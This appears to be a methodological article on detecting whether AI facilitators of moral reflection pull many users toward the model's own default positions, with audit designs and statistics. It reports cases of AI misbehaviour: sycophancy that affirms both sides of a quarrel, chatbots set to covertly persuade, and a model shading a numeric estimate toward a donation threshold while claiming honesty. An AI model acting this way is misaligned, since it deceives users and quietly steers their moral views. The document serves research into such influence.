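# Detecting directional drift in AI-assisted moral reflection across many users

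## What directional drift is and why one transcript cannot show it

AI-assisted moral reflection means thinking through a moral question in conversation with a language model. Some people do this on their own with a general-purpose chatbot. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), several commenters credit such conversations with helping them step outside a first emotional reaction and think more carefully about an ethical question. Researchers have also begun to build tools for this kind of reflection. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) presents CONSIDER, a prototype that takes a user through a structured disagreement and then summarizes where the positions converged and where they stayed apart. A facilitator is a language model that guides reflection by asking questions and raising considerations.

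Suppose a man once promised his mother that he would never move her into a care home. He believes that a promise to a parent is binding whatever the consequences. This belief is a commitment, a moral judgment or principle that he holds before reflection and may keep or change. His mother now has dementia, and he can no longer keep her safe at home. The facilitator asks what she feared when she asked for the promise, and whether he would hold his sister to the same promise. After twenty minutes, he concludes that a promise is binding unless keeping it harms the person who received it. This change is a revision. Nobody told him what to think, the questions were sensible, and he can explain his new view.

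Suppose that the same model, when someone asks it the question with no prior discussion, usually answers that people may break promises to prevent harm. That answer is its default position, and the man has moved toward it. Suppose also that noticeably more than half of the other people who changed their minds with this model did the same. Directional drift is a tendency, visible only across many users, for revisions to move toward the facilitator's default positions. The term does not imply that the movement is wrong, since the model may have the better arguments.

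### Sycophancy, homogenisation and persuasion

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answers toward what the user seems to think, so it reinforces the view each user started with. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) defines moral sycophancy as affirming the user's side in a moral conflict, whichever side the user is on. A sycophantic model will tell both parties to a quarrel that they did nothing wrong. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found in experiments that sycophancy made people more convinced they were in the right and less inclined to repair the relationship. If sycophancy were the only influence, the man with the promise would leave more convinced that it binds him, and someone who takes promises lightly would leave more convinced of that view.

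A model can flatter users and still move them all in the same direction. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports a voice experiment with 616 people in Britain on whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. One group talked with GPT-4o, to which the researchers had assigned no stance. A second model rated 98.2% of those conversations sycophantic. Even so, the group's opinions moved 0.37 points on an 11-point scale toward "not far enough", relative to a control group that answered the same questions but recorded their views aloud instead of talking with the model. The study found no association between sycophancy and opinion change, but this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because there were few non-sycophantic conversations for comparison. The shift in opinion is better supported, and flattering each user's own view would not produce it.

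Homogenisation is a fall in the spread of views across users. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) traces it to a feedback loop in which models tend to produce statistically central wording and people adopt it in their own speech and writing. Drift and homogenisation can occur together or separately. If everyone on a seven-point scale moves up by one point, the average rises but the spread stays the same. If people at 2 and 6 move to 3 and 5, the spread shrinks without changing the average.

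Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, found something close to the first case. They asked 200 American adults to write advice on other people's dilemmas. Three groups first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, under a prompt that forbade the model to make recommendations or advocate values, and a fourth group read a fixed AI-written text. Right after the conversations, all three chat groups put more weight on personal interests relative to social ones than the readers did, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point questionnaire. The shift had faded by the next task. The researchers detected no convergence in the direction of people's value profiles or in the advice they wrote. Calling the common shift drift would go too far, because the researchers did not measure the three models' own priorities and so could not establish that people had moved toward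 them.

Persuasion is ordinarily an attempt to change someone's mind on a chosen point, and a chatbot usually attempts it because it was instructed to. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to an unmodified chatbot, a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income for eight weeks, or an unmodified chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation. The open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations and the eight covert weeks by 0.034. Drift can happen without such an instruction, and it moves supporters and opponents toward the same answer, whereas the covert chatbot pushed them in opposite directions.

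Judging by the covert figure, quiet influence may be small. But the figure was low partly because basic income never came up in conversation for 40% of the covert group. Someone who sits down to reflect on a moral question has already raised the topic, which gives the AI an opening to influence them.

### A thousand users

Take 1,000 users with one commitment each, and suppose that 140 of them revise it.

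| | Facilitator without a lean | Facilitator with a lean |
|---|---|---|
| Revise toward the model's default position | 70 | 85 |
| Revise away from it | 70 | 55 |
| Keep the commitment | 860 | 860 |

The same number of people change their minds in both columns, so counting revisions cannot reveal the lean. The columns differ only in how those revisions split between the two directions. If every revision is a full change of side, the lean shifts the balance of opinion by 30 people in 1,000, or 3 percentage points. On a yes-or-no version of their basic-income question, Velez and colleagues estimated a shift of 1 point for the covert chatbot and 21 for the open conversation.

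A revision rate of 14% is realistic. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), participants spent seven minutes with an AI facilitator that was instructed to stay strictly neutral on a policy question. Afterwards, 13.8% had switched between supporting, opposing and neutral, compared with 6.4% of those who had watched an unrelated video. The even split in the left-hand column is less realistic. Over the whole study, which also included a group discussion, participants on average moved against two of the three policies, and the direction of change did not differ between those who had used the facilitator and those who had not. Opinion can shift in one direction without a model's influence, so an audit needs a control arm.

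Each of the 140 transcripts in the right-hand column contains a question, some hesitation, a consideration the user had not weighed, and a new view with a reason for it. This is true of both the 85 users who moved toward the model and the 55 who moved away. The right-hand column has 15 more revisions toward the default than the left-hand column, but nothing in the transcripts distinguishes those 15 from the other 70.

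One conversation is weak evidence of a lean, even for a reader who knows the model's default position. With the lean, a revision goes toward the default with probability 85/140, or about 0.61; without it, the probability is 0.50. Seeing one user move toward the default multiplies the odds of a lean by 0.61/0.50, or about 1.2. A reader who began at even odds would end at about 55%, or at about 44% if the user had moved away. If the revisions are independent, all 140 together are about 25 times as likely with a lean of this size as without one.

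Closer reading would not help much, because the reader cannot compare the man's conclusion with the one he would have reached with a different facilitator. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem with models' own answers in *Value Leakage*. They asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes and added that a good cause would receive a donation if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. In one run, where an estimate below 40 million would trigger the donation, Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 36 million while repeatedly asserting that it was being honest. Each adjustment alone could pass for an ordinary revision of how many spots a giraffe has. The researchers could measure the bias only by sampling many answers and comparing them with answers to a prompt that reversed the condition.

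### How a facilitator leans without stating a view

A facilitator has to choose what to ask about. In the case of the promise, it might ask three questions about the mother's safety and then end with a brief one about the value of being someone who keeps their word. Each question is fair, but the user would still spend most of the conversation on one side of the issue.

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) measured this kind of emphasis in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*. They asked eight models neutrally worded questions on 28 contested topics, requesting answers of several lengths, and collected 6,645 answers. A judge model compared each answer with a fixed list of 243 pro and con arguments, recording which ones the answer asserted and how many words it gave to each. The researchers also checked which arguments remained when the limit was 50 words, and which side came first.

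Every model leaned libertarian on social questions and left on economic ones, in which arguments it covered, which it prioritized under short length limits, and how much space it gave them. The list of arguments was slightly uneven, but the lean exceeded that unevenness everywhere except in Grok 4's coverage of economic arguments. On social topics, 62.5% of answers opened with a libertarian argument. The models raised 9.6% of authoritarian openings only to rebut them, compared with 2.0% of libertarian ones.

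The opening figure, like the 85 to 55 split, is a pattern that one answer cannot show. Every answer must begin somewhere, so a single answer that begins on the libertarian side is not evidence of a lean. The study used one-shot answers to policy questions and did not measure effects on readers. It shows that text covering both sides can still emphasise one of them, and the experiments by Rahman and colleagues and Frantzi and colleagues make it plausible that users respond to such emphasis. In the work by Frantzi and colleagues, the model without a stance not only asked questions but also introduced new facts or examples in 73% of its conversations, and each of those was another choice of what to emphasise.

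A chatbot's tone is a poor guide to whether it is causing directional drift. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) used a chatbot meant to shift users' moral judgments, with instructions to be respectful and neutral, take no sides, and end each round with a question. A good facilitator would do the same. Users' impressions are not much better as a guide, since people's ratings of the model in the study by Rahman and colleagues did not predict how far their priorities moved.

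### What an audit of transcripts can find

Reading conversations one at a time can reveal persuasion techniques. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations between five models and artificial users with 15 styles of reply, starting from questions posted on Reddit. Another model then labelled each turn with techniques from a list of 40. When the models were not told to persuade, 7,654 of 7,657 turns contained at least one technique. Logical appeal appeared in 68.9% of turns and framing in 34.3%. By comparison, 63.4% of popular human replies to the same posts contained at least one technique.

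The method can identify a model that someone has set up to persuade. When a model was explicitly instructed to persuade, framing rose by 18.4 percentage points and "reflective thinking" fell to 3.7% of turns. The method can also compare models and topics. For example, encouragement appeared in 53.1% of turns in conversations about mental health, compared with 19.6% overall.

The study has two gaps as evidence about drift. Its labels record technique but not direction, so a logical appeal for keeping the promise gets the same label as one for breaking it. Its users were also simulated, so nobody's commitments were at stake. The headline figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a measure that flags 99.96% of turns cannot separate a fair facilitator from one who favors a side, especially when the list of techniques includes encouraging reflection, which is a facilitator's job.

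Studying real users does not close the gap if each conversation is still analyzed on its own. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant was displacing the user's own judgment. Its rating scheme can find users who hand moral decisions over to the assistant. But it rates the risk of distorting value judgments as "none" when the assistant helps a user clarify their own values and offers several perspectives without imposing a judgment. The conversation about the promise fits that description, as do all 140 conversations in either column of the table. The researchers detected no case in which a user's value judgments had actually become distorted, and they cautioned that such cases could exist without leaving a trace in the transcript.

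An audit that can find drift has to compare groups of users, and it runs in this order:

1. Put the chosen moral questions to each model many times, without steering it, to establish its default positions.
2. Decide on the smallest lean worth finding, and work out from it how many users, revisions and models the audit needs.
3. Record each user's commitments before any reflection takes place.
4. Assign users at random to facilitators with different default positions, and some of them to a control arm.
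5. Ask everyone the same questions again after the conversations and record the revisions.
6. Mark each revision as toward or away from the facilitator's default position, and compare the splits across facilitators and with the control arm.
7. Check whether something other than a lean, such as noise in the first answers or stronger arguments on one side, could have produced the same pattern.

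## Establishing the model's own default positions

An auditor should establish each model's default positions before looking at any user data. Otherwise, after seeing users move toward breaking promises, the auditor could search for a prompt wording that makes the model's answers favor breaking them too, and then report drift. Filing a dated record of the defaults before the first user takes part prevents this.

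### Writing the items and sampling the answers

The auditor starts with a bank of moral items, to be rated on the same scale that users will use later. One item might be the statement "A promise to a parent is binding even if keeping it would harm them", rated on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Because the scale is shared, the difference between two models' defaults is in the same units as the shift in users' answers. Good items are ones people disagree about, so that users' answers have room to move in either direction. Famous thought experiments are a poor choice, because the model's training data may contain a standard answer.

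The items also need balanced wording. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) count 36 items on the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire, where agreement is scored as right-wing and only 20 where it is scored as left-wing. A respondent that tends to agree would land right of center whatever its politics. Each moral item therefore needs reversed versions, such as "A promise to a parent stops being binding if keeping it would harm them", which the auditor scores in reverse.

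Next, the auditor puts every item to each model many times. A workable grid has six wordings (three of them reversed), two directions for the answer scale and four descriptions of the user. Ten answers to each of the 48 combinations give 480 answers per item. The auditor should ask each question in a new conversation so that earlier answers cannot affect it, or shuffle the order if several items have to share one. The mean of the 480 answers is the default, and their standard deviation is the spread. The auditor can estimate how much of the spread is random from repeats of an identical prompt, and the rest comes from the wording, the scale or the user description.

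Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, used a similar design on 20 moral dilemmas and ten models. Each model rated both possible courses of action under 24 combinations of wording and scale, and the difference between the ratings gave a stance from −1 to 1. Stances differed by only 0.10 to 0.21 between equivalent forms of a question, while across dilemmas they covered the full range.

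Yes-or-no questions did much worse. With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to answer "no" both when asked whether it approved of an action and when asked whether it opposed it. The bias was 0.91 out of a possible 1, with 0.70 due to a preference for the word "no" and 0.21 to a preference for the option printed last. Reversing the question does not expose every such bias. GPT-5.6 Luna would have passed that check, but it favored the affirmative verdict by 0.42 when neutral labels replaced "yes" and "no".

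Free text is a good alternative for a model that handles rating scales badly. In Huang's test, 97.5% of free-text answers committed to one course of action, two judge models agreed on 99.3% of the classifications, and the median correlation with the graded ratings was .87. Huang also documents that a model's behavior changed while its name stayed the same. An auditor should therefore record the version, reasoning setting and date, and rerun part of the bank during the user study.

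### Items without a stable default

A model that answers 4 every time has a stable default in the middle of the scale, while one that splits its answers evenly between 1 and 7 has the same average but no default that users could move toward.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Running the same prompt three times produced mixed verdicts in 4 to 13% of cases, depending on the model. Trivial edits to the story changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is within that noise, but retelling it from another point of view changed 24.3%. Stories whose verdicts varied between identical runs were the most likely to get a different verdict after an edit, so repeating the prompt is an easy way to find items on which a model's default position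 is unstable.

Paraphrasing alone may reveal little. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five models each gave the same verdict on both versions in at least nine of ten pairs of paraphrases. Ten pairs is a small sample, but together with the Reddit results it suggests devoting more of the grid to user descriptions and formats than to extra paraphrases.

Forcing a model to choose can make it appear to have a default position when it has none. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "depends" or "equal preference" when comparing two values in the abstract, and the models did so in 48 to 100% of comparisons. For Llama 3.1 405B, excluding those answers raised the correlation between its stated ranking of values and its forced choices in concrete dilemmas from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the models could also abstain in the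 dilemmas, the correlation fell to near zero for many of them because too few firm choices remained to produce a ranking. An auditor should offer "it depends" as an answer and record both it and any refusals separately from midpoint answers.

The table shows invented results for two models. Higher numbers mean more agreement, and the spread is in brackets.

| Item | Model A | Model B | Gap (A − B) | Decision |
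|---|---|---|---|---|
| A promise to a parent is binding even if keeping it would harm them | 2.4 (0.5) | 4.9 (0.6) | −2.5 | Keep |
| Eating meat is wrong when other food is available | 5.1 (0.4) | 3.2 (0.7) | +1.9 | Keep |
| Adult children owe their parents care even at great cost to themselves | 3.0 (0.5) | 4.4 (0.9) | −1.4 | Keep at lower weight |
| People should report a friend who cheats on taxes | 4.2 (1.6) | 3.9 (0.5) | +0.3 | Drop |
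| Lying to spare someone's feelings is wrong | 2.8 (0.4) | 2.9 (0.3) | −0.1 | Keep for the control comparison |

The auditor here drops any item on which either model's spread exceeds 1 point, which removes the tax item. The auditor can then weight each remaining item in inverse proportion to the sum of the two models' squared spreads, so that the item on caring for parents counts a little under 60% as much as the one on promises. A later test compares the gaps between the two models' defaults with users' movements. On white lies, both models have firm defaults but there is no gap between them, so if both groups of users grew more tolerant of lying, only the control arm could show that the models had contributed.

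### The user the model seems to be addressing

A prompt that doesn't describe the user is not neutral. Törnberg and Schimmel collected 30,990 answers to political questions from six models, varying only how the user introduced themselves. With no introduction, the models answered more like Democrats than Republicans on 70 to 77% of the 500 most partisan survey questions. That share fell to between 14 and 43% when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to between 85 and 93% when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

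The researchers argue that the models were already answering as if the asker were on the left. When asked who was likely to be asking, the models described a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies. On a subset of 30 questions, they answered 75% of the time that the asker wanted the response Democrats prefer, compared with 87% when the asker had identified as progressive and 19% when the asker had identified as conservative.

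The adjustment is well supported, but its lopsidedness is harder to interpret. A share that starts above 70% has far more room to fall than to rise. The introduction also began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view". A model could take this as an instruction to answer like one, and the researchers accept that this probably explains part of the shift. Bland descriptions, such as a student doing civics homework or a retiree filling in a survey, moved the answers less than a tenth as far as the conservative one.

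A moral audit should use descriptions that real users are likely to supply, including users' own views on both sides of the question. Zhou, Littlejohn and colleagues (2026) found in *The Moral Cost of Agreement* that GPT-5.4 models shifted their moral ratings toward a user's rating most consistently when the user disapproved. Strong approval had a weak or opposite effect.

The auditor should weight each of these user types in the overall mean by its expected share of the study population, and should also report the mean for each type. For example, if a model answers 2 to people who take promises lightly and 5 to people who take them seriously, and the groups are equal in size, the overall mean is 3.5, an answer neither group receives.

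### What changes during a conversation

Direct questions and sustained argument can reveal different positions. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, tested 13 assistants on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese. A simulated user spent five turns either pressing the assistant for its opinion or arguing about the topic without asking for one. In separate conversations, the user was undecided, in favor or against. The researchers classed an assistant as sycophantic on a topic if it sided with both the user in favor and the user against. The median assistant did this on 50% of topics under direct questioning and 79% under argument.

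Llama 4 Maverick took a consistent side on 21% of topics under questioning but on only 3% under argument. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at 55%, and Kimi K2 rose from 55 to 61%. The two methods classified 24 to 74% of topics differently, depending on which of the 13 assistants was tested. Mistral Large 3 had the lowest figure, but this doesn't indicate firm views, since it was sycophantic on most topics under both methods.

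These simulated users argued with growing force, which is a harsher test than reflection, but the result still means that a default measured by questionnaire may not last five turns. A model that yields this easily could still do harm as a facilitator, because GPT-4o shifted opinions in one direction in the experiment by Frantzi and colleagues while flattering almost everyone. The questionnaire can still supply the reference direction, and a set of argued conversations can show how durable that direction is.

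Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, looked at moral advice specifically. They simulated 48,000 conversations with four models about 200 dilemmas, each with one consideration for an action and one against. A judge model scored the advice from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it"), and matched human raters exactly in 86% of a sample. They found that:

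- reversing the order of the two considerations switched the advice between for and against in 13 to 22% of cases, depending on the model;
- spreading the considerations over two turns instead of one switched it in 10 to 24% of cases;
- a view that the user stated at the start moved the advice of the GPT and Gemini models toward that view by 2 to 6.5% of the scale on average, and by as much as 75% in single cases, but had no significant effect on Claude Opus 4.6.

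The order of the considerations affected the average advice only when they arrived in separate turns, and then the later one weighed more. A one-message questionnaire would miss this effect, even if the auditor shuffled the considerations. In the case of the promise, the model's answer could depend on whether the man mentioned his mother's safety first or last. The auditor should therefore run part of the bank as short scripted conversations, with each consideration coming last equally often.

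The format of the request also affects the model's judgments. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva sent the Reddit stories without asking for a verdict, the replies implied a different judgment from those given to structured prompts in 51 to 55% of cases. The share that blamed only the narrator fell from 38% to 9%. Some of the disagreement is probably classification error, since two people labelling such replies agreed only 66% of the time, but the fall in blame is too large to dismiss as error. A facilitator talks in this looser format, so structured prompts may overstate how judgmental it will be with users.

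### Whether a stated default predicts influence

A model can describe itself consistently without behaving as it describes. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave each model 300 items about habits such as caution and wordiness, 30 times. The scores were highly consistent, but their average correlation with human ratings of the models' replies was only .09. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior better than its own answers did (0.35 against 0.24). Both results concern self-description, so they are indirect evidence about moral defaults, but they support asking a model to judge a case instead of asking what it values.

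*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring influence. The researchers told models to improve people's social media posts on contested topics while preserving each post's meaning. A set of text classifiers scored the opinion in each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor) before and after the rewrite, and the average change was the bias the model had introduced. The researchers also had each model write its own statement on the topic and scored that.

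Across pairs of a model and a topic, the opinion a model expressed correlated only loosely with the bias it introduced (r = .41), accounting for about 17% of the variation in bias. If both measures follow a normal distribution, a pair with above-average support in the model's own statement would also have an above-average bias toward support about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On atheism, the models wrote favorably about it but tended to edit other people's posts against it.

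Measurement error may have weakened the correlation. If each measure had a reliability of 0.8, the underlying correlation would be about .51, which would still leave about three quarters of the variation unexplained. The models also had largely similar opinions and biases, so much of the correlation may reflect differences between topics. The correlation therefore does not establish that, on a single topic, the model with the stronger opinion introduces the stronger bias.

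The study measured changes in text, so even a perfect correlation would not show an effect on users. A person can ignore a facilitator's suggestion or react against it. An auditor who inferred influence from a model's answers would therefore be assuming that the model's opinions shape its output, though the two are only loosely related, and that its output changes users' beliefs, which the study did not measure. The auditor can use the model's default position to decide which direction to test, but only users' revisions can show whether anyone moved that way.

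### Stated position or emphasis

The atheism result raises the question of whether the reference should be the position a model states or the side it emphasizes while facilitating. The two can differ when a chatbot is instructed to favor a side. The chatbot in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* had instructions to offer "a few key supplementary considerations" in an assigned direction and invite a minor adjustment, without explicitly telling users to change their rating. The underlying model's own opinion would have been a poor guide to what that chatbot emphasized. The two can also differ without such instructions. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) found that a model's behavioral scores varied by 23.4 percentage points on average between settings such as making its own decisions, giving advice and carrying out tasks.

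To measure emphasis, the auditor can list an equal number of considerations on each side of an item, then count the words given to each in the facilitator's conversations with scripted users, as Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan do. Words that serve two considerations count half toward each, and the auditor separately logs any consideration the facilitator raises only to dismiss. If the facilitator uses 90 words on reasons to break a promise and 30 on reasons to keep it, the score is (90 − 30)/(90 + 30), or 0.5 toward breaking it. The auditor should choose the measure in advance, because Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's three main measures ranked the models differently, with correlations of only 0.48 to 0.81.

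The stated default is the better primary reference because it uses the same scale as the users' answers, is easy to measure, and, unlike emphasis, does not depend on what a user says. A man already inclined to break his promise will lead the model to discuss his mother's safety more, so in real transcripts the emphasis could follow his change of mind instead of causing it. The emphasis scores should therefore come from scripted users, before the study begins.

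Suppose model A rates the promise item 2.4, but most of its questions are about the value of keeping one's word. Users who followed its questions would become more committed to their promises, and an audit based only on the stated default would count them as moving away from the model. An auditor who records the direction of both the stated default and the questions can test each separately and see which one users' revisions follow.

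## Measuring users' positions before and after reflection

Users may not know whether a conversation changed their views. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) describes an earlier experiment with 965 students in which many people whose answers had changed reported that their opinions had stayed the same. An audit therefore needs an answer from before the conversation and another from after it. The auditor has to decide what to ask, whether to repeat the question word for word, and how long to wait before asking again.

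### Single ratings, batteries and questionnaires

The simplest instrument is a single rating, such as the seven-point item on harmful promises that the auditor has already given to the models. It records the specific commitment that the user will discuss. However, a single rating is noisy, because a slip, a bad mood or a different reading of "harm" can distort the result, and there are no other answers to average it out.

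A battery of dilemmas averages over many cases. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 124 people 20 dilemmas and scored them by process dissociation. This method separates two inclinations that a single verdict mixes together: reluctance to break a moral rule (deontological) and willingness to do whatever has the best outcome (utilitarian). In the standard version, half of the dilemmas describe a harmful act whose benefits outweigh the harm, and half describe one whose benefits do not. If someone rejects 5 of the 10 acts in the first half and 9 of the 10 in the second, their utilitarian score is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and their deontological score is 0.5 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.83.

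A chatbot programmed with rule-based principles raised people's deontological scores and left their utilitarian scores about the same, while a chatbot programmed with utilitarian principles did the reverse. A single rating would have shown only that one group rejected more harms than the other. But answering 20 dilemmas takes a long time, and few users start with a commitment about any of them.

A value questionnaire covers general principles, so it can detect a shift across many topics, such as from loyalty toward avoiding harm. It may not detect the change in the man with the promise, who still values keeping his word and has only added an exception.

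People's answers to general moral statements are not reliably steadier than their verdicts on specific cases. The usual measure is the test-retest correlation, which describes how closely people's answers agree when they answer the same question twice with no intervention in between (1 is perfect agreement). The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which covers harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, produced correlations of .68 to .82 in one set of measurements and .46 to .75 in another.

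The best main measure for a study of drift is probably a few single ratings from the item bank, including one for the item the user goes on to discuss. The other items show whether a change spread beyond the topic of the conversation. Noise in each rating matters less than it would in a diagnosis of one person, because the audit averages over hundreds of users.

Repeating the same items makes the two answers directly comparable, but people may repeat an answer they remember, or remember the facilitator's view of that exact case. Parallel forms, two sets of different items meant to measure the same thing, avoid this problem. Half of the users take form A first and half take form B first, so any difference in difficulty between the forms cancels out. Rahman and colleagues built parallel forms of their value questionnaire for their experiment on value priorities.

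Parallel forms suit general values better than particular commitments. A man can consistently believe that he must keep a promise about a care home but may break one about selling the family house. If the first form asked about one promise and the second form asked about the other, the comparison would record a change of view that never happened. Parallel forms also require a separate default position for the models on every item in both forms.

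Lyu and colleagues used the same 20 dilemmas throughout, including in participants' discussions with the chatbot. A change in dilemma scores could therefore mean that participants' moral outlook had changed, or only that they remembered 20 verdicts. The second experiment partly addresses this, since it found that the chatbots' influence extended to people's evaluations of social and political policies. A simpler compromise for an audit is to repeat the discussed item exactly and add one or two closely related items that nobody discussed.

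### How much moral judgments change on their own

Some answers will change even without a facilitator, whatever instrument is used. In one retest, 288 adults, nearly all of them British, rated the same six sacrificial dilemmas twice, 6 to 8 days apart. In each dilemma, someone could save five people by causing the death of one, and participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the person should do it. The researchers changed the characters' names between rounds to make the stories harder to recognize.

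The average test-retest correlation was .66, ranging from .55 to .74 across individual dilemmas. People changed 49% of their ratings, by an average of almost two points on a scale that spans six points. In 14% of cases they switched verdict by crossing the midpoint, and these switches averaged 3.6 points.

A third round a week later suggests that few of these people had thought the dilemmas over and changed their minds for good reasons. A considered change of mind ought to last, but people who had changed a rating between the first two rounds had about three times the odds of changing it again. Participants who reported changing their minds through thought or discussion accounted for only about 17% of the changed ratings. Ratings of the dilemmas were also no less stable than most other moral measures, so the instability probably wasn't caused by the dilemmas being artificial.

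The 14% is close to the 13.8% of participants who changed position in the study by Li and colleagues after seven minutes with a neutral facilitator. The questions and intervals differ, and the comparison group in that study, which answered again the same day, changed less than half as often. Still, an audit that repeated its questions after a week and had no control arm (participants who answer the same questions but do not discuss them with the model) could record 140 revisions per 1,000 users that were all due to noise.

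### When to ask again

Measuring right after the conversation captures the effect while the facilitator's questions are fresh and almost nobody has dropped out. But it also picks up changes that won't last. The shift in priorities that Rahman and colleagues found had faded by the next task, so a single immediate measurement would have overstated its importance.

Lyu and colleagues took measurements a week before the conversations, after each dilemma during them, and two weeks later. They judged two weeks long enough for people to forget their earlier answers and for mere compliance to wear off. During the conversations, the groups using the two chatbots differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. The researchers describe the decay as slight, which is fair for the utilitarian gap, but the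 deontological gap shrank by about two fifths.

An auditor can follow the same timetable and name the main comparison in advance. The immediate answer better shows whether a facilitator has any directional influence, while the later one is more useful for deciding how much to worry about it. Taking the first measurement a week earlier makes it harder for participants to recall their answers or connect them with the conversation. But it also allows a week of unrelated changes, which lowers the test-retest correlation and so increases the number of users the audit needs.

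Each extra round also loses participants. In the dilemma retest, absences and failed attention checks reduced 461 recruits to 288 usable pairs of answers, and 241 remained after the third round. According to *Balancing precision and retention in experimental design*, the usual argument for before-and-after measurement assumes that it doesn't reduce the sample.

Losing users before the follow-up distorts the result more if the loss depends on what happened in the conversation. Suppose that 70 users move toward the facilitator's default position and 70 move away from it. If 5 of the first group and 20 of the second skip the follow-up, the auditor finds that 65 of the remaining 115 users, or 57%, moved toward the default, although the facilitator has no lean. Users who felt pushed and reacted against it might plausibly skip the follow-up.

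Comparing starting positions cannot rule out bias from dropout, because users who miss the follow-up may have started from similar positions to those who return but moved differently. Measuring positions immediately after reflection lets the auditor compare the first movements of the two groups. The auditor should also compare dropout rates between facilitators and recalculate the result on the assumption that the missing users moved in ways that would weaken the finding.

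### Effects of the first measurement

Asking people to rate a promise before they talk about it may start their reflection early (a priming effect), commit them to a position they then feel they should defend (a consistency effect), or reveal what the researchers are interested in (a demand effect). For a long time, many survey researchers avoided asking first because of these effects.

Clifford, Sheagley and Piston's *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias* challenged the habit of asking the outcome question only after the treatment. In its six experiments, asking it beforehand as well made the results much more precise and introduced little to no bias. Jordan and colleagues then ran a much larger test, repeating six known experiments with 13,163 American adults. In one, people learn how little of the federal budget goes to foreign aid. They randomly varied whether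 participants answered the outcome question beforehand, and found that asking first consistently made the treatments look slightly weaker. They still recommend it in most cases, even when the two questions are close together in a short survey, because the gain in precision outweighs the small bias.

This kind of loss matters little if an audit finds drift, since the true influence would be somewhat larger than the estimate, but it matters more if the audit finds none. The treatments in these experiments were also just a sentence or two of text, whereas people who reflect examine the answer they have just given. Someone who has stated a moral principle may defend it harder than an opinion about imported medicines.

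The Solomon four-group design tests for this directly. The researcher assigns people at random to four groups, two of which skip the first measurement. The averages below are invented.

| Group | First measurement | Conversation | Average afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | With the facilitator, about the promise | 4.6 |
| 2 | Yes | About something else | 5.0 |
| 3 | No | With the facilitator, about the promise | 4.2 |
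| 4 | No | About something else | 5.0 |

The facilitator lowers agreement by 0.4 points among people who answered beforehand and by 0.8 points among those who did not, so stating a view first halves the facilitator's effect. This is a statistical interaction between the first measurement and the conversation. A difference between groups 2 and 4 would have meant that the first measurement changed people's answers even without the facilitator.

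The full design needs many participants because the interaction's standard error is twice that of the facilitator's average effect. Detecting an interaction as large as that effect therefore takes four times as many people as detecting the effect itself. We also can't measure how individuals in groups 3 and 4 revised their positions, because we don't know their initial positions. It makes sense to use the full design once, in a pilot study, and then measure everyone beforehand in the audit itself.

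Participants who guess the study's purpose are harder to deal with. They may change their answers if they think the study is about changing one's mind, and if they can tell which answer the facilitator favors, they may move toward it. Placing the discussed item among a dozen others partly hides it. If a control group has an equally long conversation about another topic, both groups have similar reasons to be suspicious. At the end, the auditor can ask everyone what they thought the study was for and check whether the result holds among those who guessed wrong.

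### Regression to the mean

Noise in the first answer does more than add random revisions, because it also gives them a direction. Suppose that each answer is a lasting view plus some noise, and that the noise in the second answer is equally large but unrelated to the noise in the first. The test-retest correlation r is then the share of the variation in first answers that comes from lasting differences between people. When someone answers well above the average, only that share of the distance is likely to reflect their view. The rest is probably noise, which will not repeat itself. So:

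expected second answer = mean + r × (first answer − mean)

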